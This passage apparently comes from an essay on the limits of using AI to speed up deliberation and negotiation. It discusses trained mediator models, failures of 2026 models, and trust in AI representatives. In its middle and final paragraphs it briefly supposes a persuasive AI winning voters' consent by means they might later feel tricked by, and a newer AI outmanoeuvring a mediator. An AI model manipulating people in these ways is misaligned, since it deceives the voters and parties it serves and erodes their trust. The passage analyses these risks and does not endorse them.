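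This reply is strongest for the steps limited by skill. With better AI, drafting and analysis would take almost no effort, and the search for compromises would probably be much faster. But newer models don't automatically do better, even at these steps. When Tessler and colleagues compared their specially trained Chinchilla with a larger, newer model that was only given instructions, Chinchilla did better. They expected a newer model with the same special training to beat both. The failures in *Worse Together* came from leading models of 2026, so greater ability had not removed them, although better instructions removed some.

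The case that AI can speed up deliberation and negotiation is much weaker for steps that depend on elections, attention or trust. People might save time by letting AI representatives deliberate for them, as *Habermolt* explores. But they would have to trust those representatives, and might spend the time they saved checking what the representatives had agreed to. A sufficiently persuasive AI might win voters' consent in days, but voters who later felt tricked could withdraw that consent just as fast.

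Stronger AI would also arrive at a bad time for choosing a mediator, because governments would have only weeks to examine a new system while everyone had reason to worry about what such systems might do. They could allow more time by selecting and testing one years earlier. But a model that both sides had inspected for two years would be two years out of date when they needed it, and the side with the newest AI could use it to outmanoeuvre the mediator.
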